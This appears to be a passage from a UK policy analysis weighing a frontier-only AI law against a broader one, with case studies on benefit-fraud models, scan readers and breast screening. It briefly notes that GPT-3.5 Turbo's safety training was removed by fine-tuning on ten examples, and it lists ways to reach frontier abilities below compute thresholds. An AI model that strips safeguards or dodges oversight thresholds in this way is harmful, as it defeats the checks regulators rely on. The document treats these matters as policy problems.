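The Commission chose a high figure so that ordinary businesses, like the law firm with its contracts, could adapt models without taking on a developer's duties. It accepted that few modifications would reach the figure at first. A company that reaches it has to document only its own changes, but if the original model posed systemic risk, the heavier safety duties also apply. However, the test measures the effort that goes into a modification, and a little effort can change a model a great deal. In 2023 researchers removed much of the safety training from GPT-3.5 Turbo,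 an OpenAI model, by fine-tuning it on only ten examples.

*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) summarises a different test that Hacker and Holweg proposed in 2025, which would sort modifications by type. New instructions and minor fine-tuning would be insubstantial, while major retraining or removing a model's safeguards would be substantial. This test would cover the ten-example attack, which the compute test misses. But it would bring back arguments over definitions, since somebody would have to decide when fine-tuning stops being minor.

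Both tests depend on companies telling the truth. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that no existing regime has an independent technical way to check whether a developer has used distillation or fine-tuning to get round a compute threshold.

### Agents assembled from several models

In 2025 researchers at Stanford University and the Chan Zuckerberg Biohub described a system called the Virtual Lab. They gave copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o different roles, such as immunologist and critic, and had them work on a research problem under a scientist's direction. The agents chose three specialised tools: AlphaFold-Multimer, the protein-modelling program Rosetta and an earlier member of the ESM family. They wrote code to connect the tools and used them to design 92 nanobodies, small antibody fragments, to attach to the virus that causes Covid-19. Two looked promising against recent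 variants in laboratory tests.

No part of the Virtual Lab could have done this alone, because GPT-4o cannot model a protein's structure accurately and the protein tools cannot plan a project. OpenAI has not published GPT-4o's training compute, but outside estimates put it between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP, so it probably exceeds the EU's threshold but not California's. The protein tools are far below both. If the researchers replaced GPT-4o with an open model like DeepSeek's distilled 32-billion-parameter model, no component would exceed either threshold, though the system might not work as well.

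Parliament could try adding together the compute used to train each component. Three models trained with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP each would then count as 1.5 × 10²⁵ and exceed the EU's threshold. But a hospital that linked a translation model, a booking assistant and a note-taking tool could then count as a frontier developer without training anything. Three copies of one model working together on a difficult task would still count as 5 × 10²⁴, because the developer trained it only once.

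*Beyond Training* (2026) cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos on four ways to get frontier abilities while staying under a training threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, letting a model work for much longer on each task, reusing parts of existing models, and expanding an existing model. A team building an agent could combine several of these.

Testing the whole agent would be more informative than counting compute. But the team that built it can replace a model or add a tool in an afternoon, and the earlier results may then no longer hold. Each model's developer may have tested its own product properly without knowing about the other models. Only the team that combined them knows what the whole system contains, and that team may be two researchers with no experience of safety testing.

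### Where the tests disagree

The table shows whether each test would put these systems under a frontier law. The compute test uses the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ and California's of 10²⁶, and the company size test uses California's revenue threshold of $500 million. A system meets the capability test if it could give serious help with a cyber or biological attack, and the purpose test if its supplier offers it for general use.

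| System | Compute | Company size | Capability | Intended purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note-taking tool built on GPT-4 | Model: probably in the EU, not in California | OpenAI yes; product company no | Model perhaps; product no | No |
| Bank's fraud assistant built on GPT-5 mini | Model: OpenAI has published no figure | OpenAI yes; a large bank also yes | Model perhaps; product unlikely | No |
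| ESM3, downloadable version | No | No | Disputed | No |
| DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student | No | Depends on who does the distilling | Perhaps | Yes |
| Virtual Lab | One component in the EU, none in California | OpenAI yes; the researchers no | Unknown without a test of the whole system | Unclear; it could take on other research |

People disagree about the two products mostly because some are classifying the model and others the product. GPT-4 is general-purpose and the note-taking tool is not, so both answers can be right. A law that specified whether it applied to the model or the product would settle most of the disagreement.

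The tests give different results on whether ESM3 is dangerous enough to regulate. Tests based on compute, company size and purpose all exclude it, and only a capability test might include it. If Parliament wants the law to cover models like this, it cannot rely on the three tests that are easiest to apply.

Company size is the least helpful test for the distilled model, because the result depends on who trained the model and not on the model itself. A test based on purpose works better, because the distilled model is plainly general-purpose, but it would also cover thousands of harmless general-purpose models.

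### Two layers of rules

Defenders of a frontier law can reply that many good laws have unclear boundaries. The MHRA decides case by case whether some herbal products and cosmetics are medicines, and these hard cases are not generally seen as a reason for Britain to stop regulating medicines. A frontier regulator could publish guidance, rule on difficult cases and correct its mistakes.

That is fair for large developers. The gradual approach that Schuett and colleagues recommend assumes, among other things, that frontier developers can handle regulatory uncertainty. OpenAI can pay lawyers to discuss a borderline model with a regulator for six months. The team behind a protein model or a hospital agent may not be able to afford that. Several of the hard cases involve teams like these.

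The reply is stronger if the law has two layers. Parliament would put duties on whoever develops a powerful general-purpose model, and the rules for each use would cover products built on it. The EU already makes this distinction. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a company that supplies a model is responsible for the model, and a company that builds it into a system is responsible for the system.

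Two layers of rules would largely resolve the cases of the note-taking tool and the fraud assistant. The developer would have to test the model and deal with serious faults, the product company would have to adapt it safely, and the hospital or bank would still answer to the patient or customer. This would require the UK to copy the EU's duty to pass information down the supply chain. The UK would also need a product rule for tools that no regulator currently covers, because otherwise no rules in the lower layer would apply to them.

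Responsibility for fine-tuned and distilled models is only partly settled. The original developer keeps its duties, and a company that heavily retrains a model takes on duties of its own. But a lightly modified model with its safeguards removed can still fall outside both sets of duties. Parliament could make anyone who supplies such a model responsible for it, regardless of compute. This would be realistic to enforce against a company selling the model in Britain, but much less so against an anonymous person who uploads it to a website abroad.

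ESM3 is in neither layer. It is not a general-purpose model, and a scientist who downloads it for research has not bought a regulated product. Most people would agree that the model is narrow, so the problem is not a blurred boundary. ESM3 needs a separate rule. Qureshi and colleagues suggest export controls, biotechnology law, and letting the EU designate a model as a systemic risk even if it is not general-purpose. A British law could give ministers a similar power over specialised models, subject to a vote in Parliament. A short list of biological models would leave fraud detectors and scan readers alone, but the law would no longer be strictly frontier-only.

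Whether the rules reach an assembled agent depends on who builds it. If a company sells the agent, the product layer can require the company to test the whole system and retest it after major changes. If a hospital builds one for its own staff, healthcare rules can require the same. Neither layer would do much about someone who downloads several small models and connects them at home. If that person uses the agent to break into a network, they commit an offence under the Computer Misuse Act 1990, but the police would probably learn of the agent only after the attack.

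## Do the harms of narrow AI call for a law covering all AI?

A frontier-only law would not cover the software that picks out British benefit claims for fraud checks, because it does only one job. Critics of the frontier-only approach say narrow tools like this are harming people now, while the most serious dangers of frontier AI are still mostly predictions. Many want a law that covers all AI.

Critics also object to the scope of the bill Labour promised in 2024. A witness told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that the government had described that scope as "tomorrow's models, not today's", so the bill might not cover even ChatGPT.

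A harm caused by AI does not always call for a new AI law. Sometimes Parliament has never imposed the duty that would have prevented the harm, and sometimes the duty exists but nobody enforces it.

### Choosing which claimants to investigate

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has used a machine learning model to flag possibly fraudulent requests for advances on Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age. In February 2024 it compared how the model treated different groups and found a "statistically significant outcome disparity". The model wrongly flagged some groups more often than others, by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The Guardian reported the findings in December 2024, after the Public Law Project, a legal charity, obtained the analysis under freedom of information law.

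The department withheld details such as which nationalities fared worst. It had not yet tested for bias by race, sex or religion. It concluded that there was no immediate concern about discrimination and stressed that officials make the final decision.

Another DWP model rated housing benefit claims by the risk that the payment was wrong. In a pilot, 64 per cent of the claims it rated high-risk were wrong. In general use, the figure was between 34 and 37 per cent in each of the three years to 2023, according to data that the campaign group Big Brother Watch obtained. Officials therefore checked more than 200,000 people whose claims were correct. The model may still have been better than choosing claims at random, but the pilot was a poor guide to its later performance.

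It is harder than it sounds to say what a fair fraud model would look like. Take two invented groups of 10,000 claimants. Fraud is twice as common in group B, and the model catches 80 per cent of fraud and wrongly flags 5 per cent of honest people in each group:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claims | 200 | 400 |
| Fraudulent claims flagged | 160 | 320 |
| Honest claims flagged | 490 | 480 |
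| Share of flags that are wrong | 75% | 60% |

Honest claimants in both groups are equally likely to be flagged, so by that measure the model is fair. But a flag is more likely to be wrong in group A. The DWP could require a higher score before flagging someone in group A, but it would then miss more of that group's fraud. When fraud rates differ between groups, no imperfect model can equalise all three measures: the share of fraud missed, the share of honest people flagged, and the share of flags that are wrong. A law that only told public bodies to avoid bias would leave them to choose which measure to use.

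The DWP already had a duty to consider how its model affected equality, and no court has ruled that it breached that duty. But Parliament has not given claimants a right to see the results. Government policy requires departments to publish records of the algorithms they use, but that policy is not a statute, and the records need not include a full analysis of a tool's errors.

*Written evidence (RAI0087) submitted to the Joint Committee on Human Rights* (2026) recommends compulsory bias assessments for high-risk systems and a "reverse burden of proof" for victims of algorithmic discrimination. Equality law already shifts the burden to the defendant once a claimant produces facts that suggest discrimination. A claimant who cannot see the model's error rates will struggle to produce such facts. A duty to publish the assessments might therefore help claimants more than another change to the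 burden of proof.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The best-known European case involved much worse treatment. From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a risk model to choose which childcare benefit applications its staff should check, and one of the model's indicators was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Officials often made parents they accused of fraud or error repay the whole year's benefit, sometimes tens of thousands of euros, because of a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution. Tens of thousands of families suffered, and the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

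The model was only part of the cause. Officials had begun treating parents this harshly before the model existed, and they singled out whole groups of families in their own fraud investigations. Until October 2019, the country's highest administrative court accepted that the benefits law allowed all-or-nothing repayments. A software standard would not have changed how the court read that law.

The law was adequate for dealing with the model itself, but enforcement was slow. The Dutch data protection regulator found in 2020 that the tax authority's use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. It fined the tax authority €2.75 million in December 2021, more than eight years after the model came into use. The regulator relied on data protection law, which applies to fraud models of any size. British law also covers this kind of discrimination, since the Equality Act treats nationality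 as part of race.

A general AI law might still have helped if it had forced the tax authority to show someone the list of indicators before using the model. Citizenship would have been easy to spot on that list. The parents couldn't complain about it because they couldn't see the list.

### When a scan reader misses more in some patients

In a 2021 *Nature Medicine* study, Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues tested models trained on more than 700,000 chest X-rays from American datasets. Underdiagnosis, where a model reports no finding in a patient who has a disease, was more common in women, people under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. Patients in several of these groups could face an even higher risk.

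Newer systems have the same problem. In 2025 Yang and colleagues reported in *Science Advances* that a more general model for reading chest X-rays underdiagnosed marginalised groups more often than radiologists did, with especially high rates among Black women. They tested the model on five datasets from different parts of the world.

Developers can reduce such gaps, but the correction may not hold at other hospitals. An earlier study by Yang's group, from 2024, found that models adjusted to be fair on one hospital's patients were often no longer fair on another's. A certificate issued before the sale therefore cannot guarantee that a tool will be fair wherever it is used, so each hospital needs to monitor it on its own patients.

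These studies show that an average accuracy figure can hide a serious fault. They tested research models on stored images, so they do not measure how many patients commercial products have harmed. A radiologist may also catch what the software misses.

British device law requires clinical evidence but does not expressly require every manufacturer of an AI tool that reads medical scans to publish its error rates by sex or ethnicity. A public hospital must consider equality when it buys the tool, but the manufacturer holds most of the evidence. In 2024 an independent review of bias in medical devices, led by Dame Margaret Whitehead, recommended putting all but the simplest AI devices in Class IIa or higher, so that an outside body would check them. The medicines regulator (MHRA) can close much of this gap through device law, with or without a general AI Act.

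### The benefits of AI in breast screening

The strongest evidence for a narrow tool also comes from medical imaging. In the MASAI trial, researchers in Sweden randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary breast screening or to screening supported by AI. In the ordinary group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

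| | AI-supported | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| False positives | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The radiologists also had 44 per cent fewer readings to do. Finding more cancers is not always a benefit, because some would never have made the woman ill. If the software had merely found harmless cancers while missing dangerous ones, more cancers would have appeared between screenings. The last row, published in *The Lancet* in January 2026, shows that the AI group did no worse on this measure. The small difference in its favour could be chance.

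The trial used one product and one make of mammography machine in one country, and the researchers did not collect data on ethnicity. So the best evidence that a scan reader helps patients cannot show whether it helps all of them equally.

The software in the MASAI trial was already subject to European device law, so the trial does not show that rules hold back good tools either. A new law could delay similar tools if it repeated the same checks, but it could also lead to evidence on ethnicity, which the trial lacks.

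### Lord Holmes's bill

Lord Holmes of Richmond first introduced his Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill in November 2023. It passed the Lords but fell when the 2024 general election was called. He introduced it again in March 2025. Neither version became law. In *Parliamentary One Pager AI Bill* (2026), Holmes calls for "a cross-cutting, principles-based, outcomes-focused AI Bill" and rejects the government's approach as "wait and see".

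The bill would give legal force to the principles in the 2023 white paper. It would also create an AI Authority, whose job would include monitoring how well the whole regulatory framework was working (Holmes, 2025). The Authority would look for gaps between regulators and help them take a consistent approach. It would not take over their work, so the MHRA would still approve scan readers.

The bill would require businesses that develop, deploy or use AI to have a designated AI officer. It would also strengthen duties on labelling, auditing and the use of copyright works, according to Holmes in *The urgent need for UK AI legislation now*. These measures address much more than bias in narrow tools, and the copyright dispute is mainly about how companies train general-purpose models.

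Holmes's strongest example is recruitment, which has no regulator of its own. An AI Authority could identify this gap, but someone would still need the staff and powers to close it.

### The Ada Lovelace Institute and public opinion

The Ada Lovelace Institute has argued for wider AI law since at least 2023. Its report that year, *Regulating AI in the UK*, said that large parts of the economy, such as recruitment, were unregulated or only partly regulated. The Institute wanted Parliament to put the white paper's principles into law and give regulators the money and powers to apply them. It also wanted action on foundation models, so it supported regulating both narrow and general systems.

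The public seems to agree. According to Hansard, Lord Clement-Jones told peers in June that the institute had found 89 per cent support for an independent AI regulator with enforcement powers. He added that 48 per cent rejected lighter rules to keep pace with other countries. In an earlier survey of 3,513 people by the institute and the Alan Turing Institute, 72 per cent said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI.

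These figures are good evidence that people want somebody to have the power to act. They are much weaker evidence of whether people would prefer one regulator to thirteen. 48 per cent is also not a majority, so opinion on international competition is more divided than the first figure suggests.

### What the Joint Committee on Human Rights wants

*Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, published by the Joint Committee on Human Rights on 14 September 2026, contains the fullest proposal for a wider law. The committee, a cross-party group of MPs and peers, held an inquiry lasting more than a year, with over 70 written submissions and ten oral evidence sessions.

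The committee heard about software that profiles prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and Minority Ethnic people, and about systems that flag workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause. It concluded that the law is "patchy and confused" and that powerful developers can too easily pass liability to the organisations that use their systems. The committee distinguishes "task-specific" AI from generative AI built on foundation models, but wants its bill to cover both.

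Under the committee's proposal, regulation would depend on risk (Rijo, 2026, *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI*). Low-risk uses, such as shopping, planning social events and simple administration, would face lighter requirements. Systems with a high risk of harming human rights would need approval before anyone could supply or deploy them. Some uses, such as subliminal techniques and inferring people's emotions, would be illegal, with the final list to follow a public consultation.

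The committee would create one statutory AI regulator. According to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*, the regulator could test systems, block launches, order products off the market and provide affordable remedies to people harmed. Organisations would have to tell people when AI significantly affects them, and developers would have to give their customers enough information to do their own checks.

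Here is how this might work for three narrow tools:

- **The DWP's fraud model** would be a strong candidate for prior approval, because a wrong decision can leave someone without money. The regulator could ask for error rates by race and sex before the department used it.
- **A scan reader** would probably be high-risk too, but it may already need an approved body's certificate. Parliament would have to decide whether that certificate was enough or the manufacturer needed a second approval.
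- **A bank's fraud detector** is harder to place, because the same model may decline a single card payment and freeze a whole account.

The law would need to specify whether "high risk" includes financial fraud detection. The EU had to write an explicit exception for it into one of its high-risk categories, and British lawmakers would probably need to write a similar exception or deliberately decide against one.

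The committee's plan would also regulate frontier AI. It would prohibit developing or supplying very powerful systems that could cause widespread and very serious harm, including by evading human control, and would require developers of powerful models to submit new ones to AISI. The committee's chair, Alex Sobel, introduced his bill to ban superintelligence the day before the committee agreed the report. Concern about frontier AI can therefore be a reason for a parliamentarian to support a wide law.

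Campaigners have taken up the proposal. In a report backed by three parliamentarians, the Open Rights Group had already asked for a watchdog able to block AI deployments and require audits, according to MLex's *UK urged to create independent AI watchdog by privacy campaign group* (2026). The group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026) complained that ministers had missed the 14 November deadline for replying to the committee. When ministers replied, they said they would keep the current framework under review but did not commit to an AI bill, a new oversight body or a statutory AISI, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up*.

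### New powers or better enforcement?

Some of the committee's witnesses doubted that the law was the main problem. Mondaq reports that the ICO, the data protection regulator, said AI's challenges to privacy were complex but not "insurmountable under the current legislation". Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* reports that regulators at a February session stressed funding and closer cooperation, and warned that legal powers alone would not be enough. At least 13 UK regulators have remits that involve AI.

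The Dutch case supports the regulators' argument, even though they have an interest in asking for money and defending their existing powers. A data protection authority already had the law it needed but took years to use it. A new regulator could be just as slow, particularly if it had to approve thousands of high-risk systems in its first year.

The ICO's confidence also covers only some of the harms of narrow AI, since the regulator can act on the misuse of personal data but cannot stop an AI tool that reads medical scans from going on sale. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) points out that regulators lack the power to test AI systems before release or to block them. The MHRA's device rules are an important exception, but nothing comparable exists for benefit-fraud models or recruitment software. Better funding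 would not let regulators enforce such checks on these systems, because the law does not require them.

### One regulator or many

Lord Harper and Lord Markham both defend existing regulators but would use the law differently. In the June debate Harper, who opposes a single AI regulator, supported "a relatively short piece of legislation" that would make existing regulators apply common principles alongside their duties on growth. His proposal is close to Holmes's bill, which would also put the principles into statute and leave sector regulators in place, but would add the AI Authority, AI officers and the duties on labelling and copyright.

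Markham thought it "impossible for one AI regulator to act across all those fields" and preferred to make each regulator responsible for AI in its own area. His objection is much stronger against the Joint Committee's regulator, which could overrule others by withdrawing a product, than against an authority that coordinates them. Britain also already has regulators that work across every sector. The ICO, for example, deals with personal data in hospitals, banks and schools, although it doesn't decide whether a cancer diagnosis is sound.

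Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026), of the law firm Brabners, also think a central body might lack specialist knowledge and impose one approach on very different industries (*AI & Human Rights*). Defence is an extreme case of these differences. Baroness Antrobus, a Labour peer, told the June debate that AI in warfare needs its own rules, and the EU excludes military systems from its AI Act.

Lord Thomas of Cwmgiedd, a former Lord Chief Justice, came to the opposite conclusion by looking at the legal sector. He listed the problems AI raises for lawyers, including confidentiality, bias, copyright and automated decisions, and said they were "exactly the same as exist elsewhere". He wanted one set of principles with adjustments for each sector, preferably under a single regulator. His list is a convincing argument for shared principles but a weaker one for a single regulator, since confidentiality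 in a law firm and safety in an X-ray department need different experts.

### The cost to small firms

Lord Young of Acton's warning that compliance favours large companies applies much more strongly to a law covering all AI than to a frontier-only law. Small costs to each business can add up to a large total. If 500,000 small businesses using AI each spent 15 hours a year on a new duty, at £30 an hour, they would spend £225 million a year between them. If ten frontier developers each spent £5 million on compliance, the total would be £50 million, and those companies could afford it more easily.

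Holmes's proposal for AI officers is open to this objection if it would require one at a café that uses a chatbot to write its menus. Ministers could exempt small or low-risk users, and the Joint Committee says the law should not place unjustified burdens on businesses. But a company would still have to work out its risk category before it could benefit from lighter rules.

Size is a poor reason to exempt every small firm, though, because a ten-person company can sell recruitment software to a hundred employers, each of which may reject thousands of applicants. An exemption based on what the tool is used to decide would protect those applicants better and still exempt the café.

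### Would a wide bill delay frontier rules?

Harper did not want Parliament to repeat its experience with the Online Safety Act and still be "talking about the legislation in seven years' time". A wide bill would give Parliament more to argue about, including copyright, recruitment, policing and benefits, and a dispute over any of these could delay the clauses on frontier AI. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee avoids most of these arguments by asking for a separate AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. The committee wants a frontier regulator, separate from AISI, that could pause risky training and block releases.

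The EU's experience with a single wide law is mixed. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, but it was not adopted until 2024. Late in the negotiations, France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for foundation models, and the dispute threatened to delay the rules for narrow uses as well. However, the Act's general-purpose duties took effect well ahead of the main high-risk duties on narrow tools, so a country that passes one wide law can still bring its most urgent parts into force early.

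Baroness Harding of Winscombe, a Conservative, wants an even slower process, with a commission like the Warnock committee on embryo research, followed by a green paper and a white paper, because she thinks society needs to debate the moral questions first. Warnock's committee began work in 1982, and Parliament passed the resulting Act in 1990. Taking that long would be hard to defend for frontier AI after the break-ins of 2026, but it might suit less urgent questions, such as which decisions about people a machine should never make.

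A narrow bill carries the opposite risk. After passing it, ministers might feel they had dealt with AI, and benefit claimants could wait many years for another AI bill.

### Doing both

The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024) proposed a way to avoid that. The institute had brought together people from industry, universities and civil society when Labour was expected to introduce a narrow frontier bill. They accepted the case for one, provided the government strengthened sector regulators at the same time and published a timetable for closing other gaps before the next election. They also suggested calling it a "frontier-AI safety bill", because "AI bill" would overstate its scope.

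The frontier half of the plan would turn developers' voluntary commitments into legal duties, though without copying them word for word into an Act. At first, these duties would apply only to well-resourced developers. AISI would become independent but would not regulate, because the group feared that companies would trust it less if it did. A frontier regulator might follow later.

Existing regulators would oversee narrow tools, with more money, expertise and powers. The paper compared the £10 million the government had set aside for regulators' AI skills with £400 million for AISI up to the end of the decade. Split equally among 13 regulators, the £10 million would come to about £770,000 each. Departments would be responsible for finding gaps in regulation, such as education software, which has no regulator. AISI could share its tools and findings so that the 13 regulators did not each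 have to build a testing team.

| Proposal | Narrow AI | Frontier AI | Who would enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holmes | Common principles, AI officers, labelling and audits | The same law | Existing regulators, with an AI Authority to coordinate them |
| Joint Committee on Human Rights | Duties by risk; prior approval for high-risk systems | Ban on systems that could escape control; new models go to AISI | One new regulator |
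| Harper | Common principles in a short Act | Continued AISI testing | Existing regulators |
| Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee | Mostly outside its frontier proposals | A safety and security bill | A frontier regulator separate from AISI |
| Tony Blair Institute | Better-funded regulators and new laws for specific gaps | Binding duties on well-resourced developers | Existing regulators; perhaps a frontier regulator later |

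The paper said in September 2024 that frontier systems posed only limited cyber and biological risks and that restrictive rules were not yet needed. That assessment is now badly out of date. AI agents have since broken into real organisations, which strengthens the case for the frontier bill and weakens the case for delaying its regulator.

The paper's plan for narrow tools works best for AI that reads medical scans. The MHRA could require error rates by sex and ethnicity, and monitoring at each hospital, without waiting for a general AI law. The plan does less for benefit claimants, because no sector regulator supervises the DWP the way the MHRA supervises device makers. Parliament could pass a short law requiring public bodies to test fraud models for bias before use and publish the results. Details that would help fraudsters could be left out of the published results but shown to independent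 inspectors.

Such a duty could go in the same bill as the frontier rules or in a separate one. The institute's plan depended on ministers publishing the timetable alongside the frontier bill, but two years later they have not introduced one.
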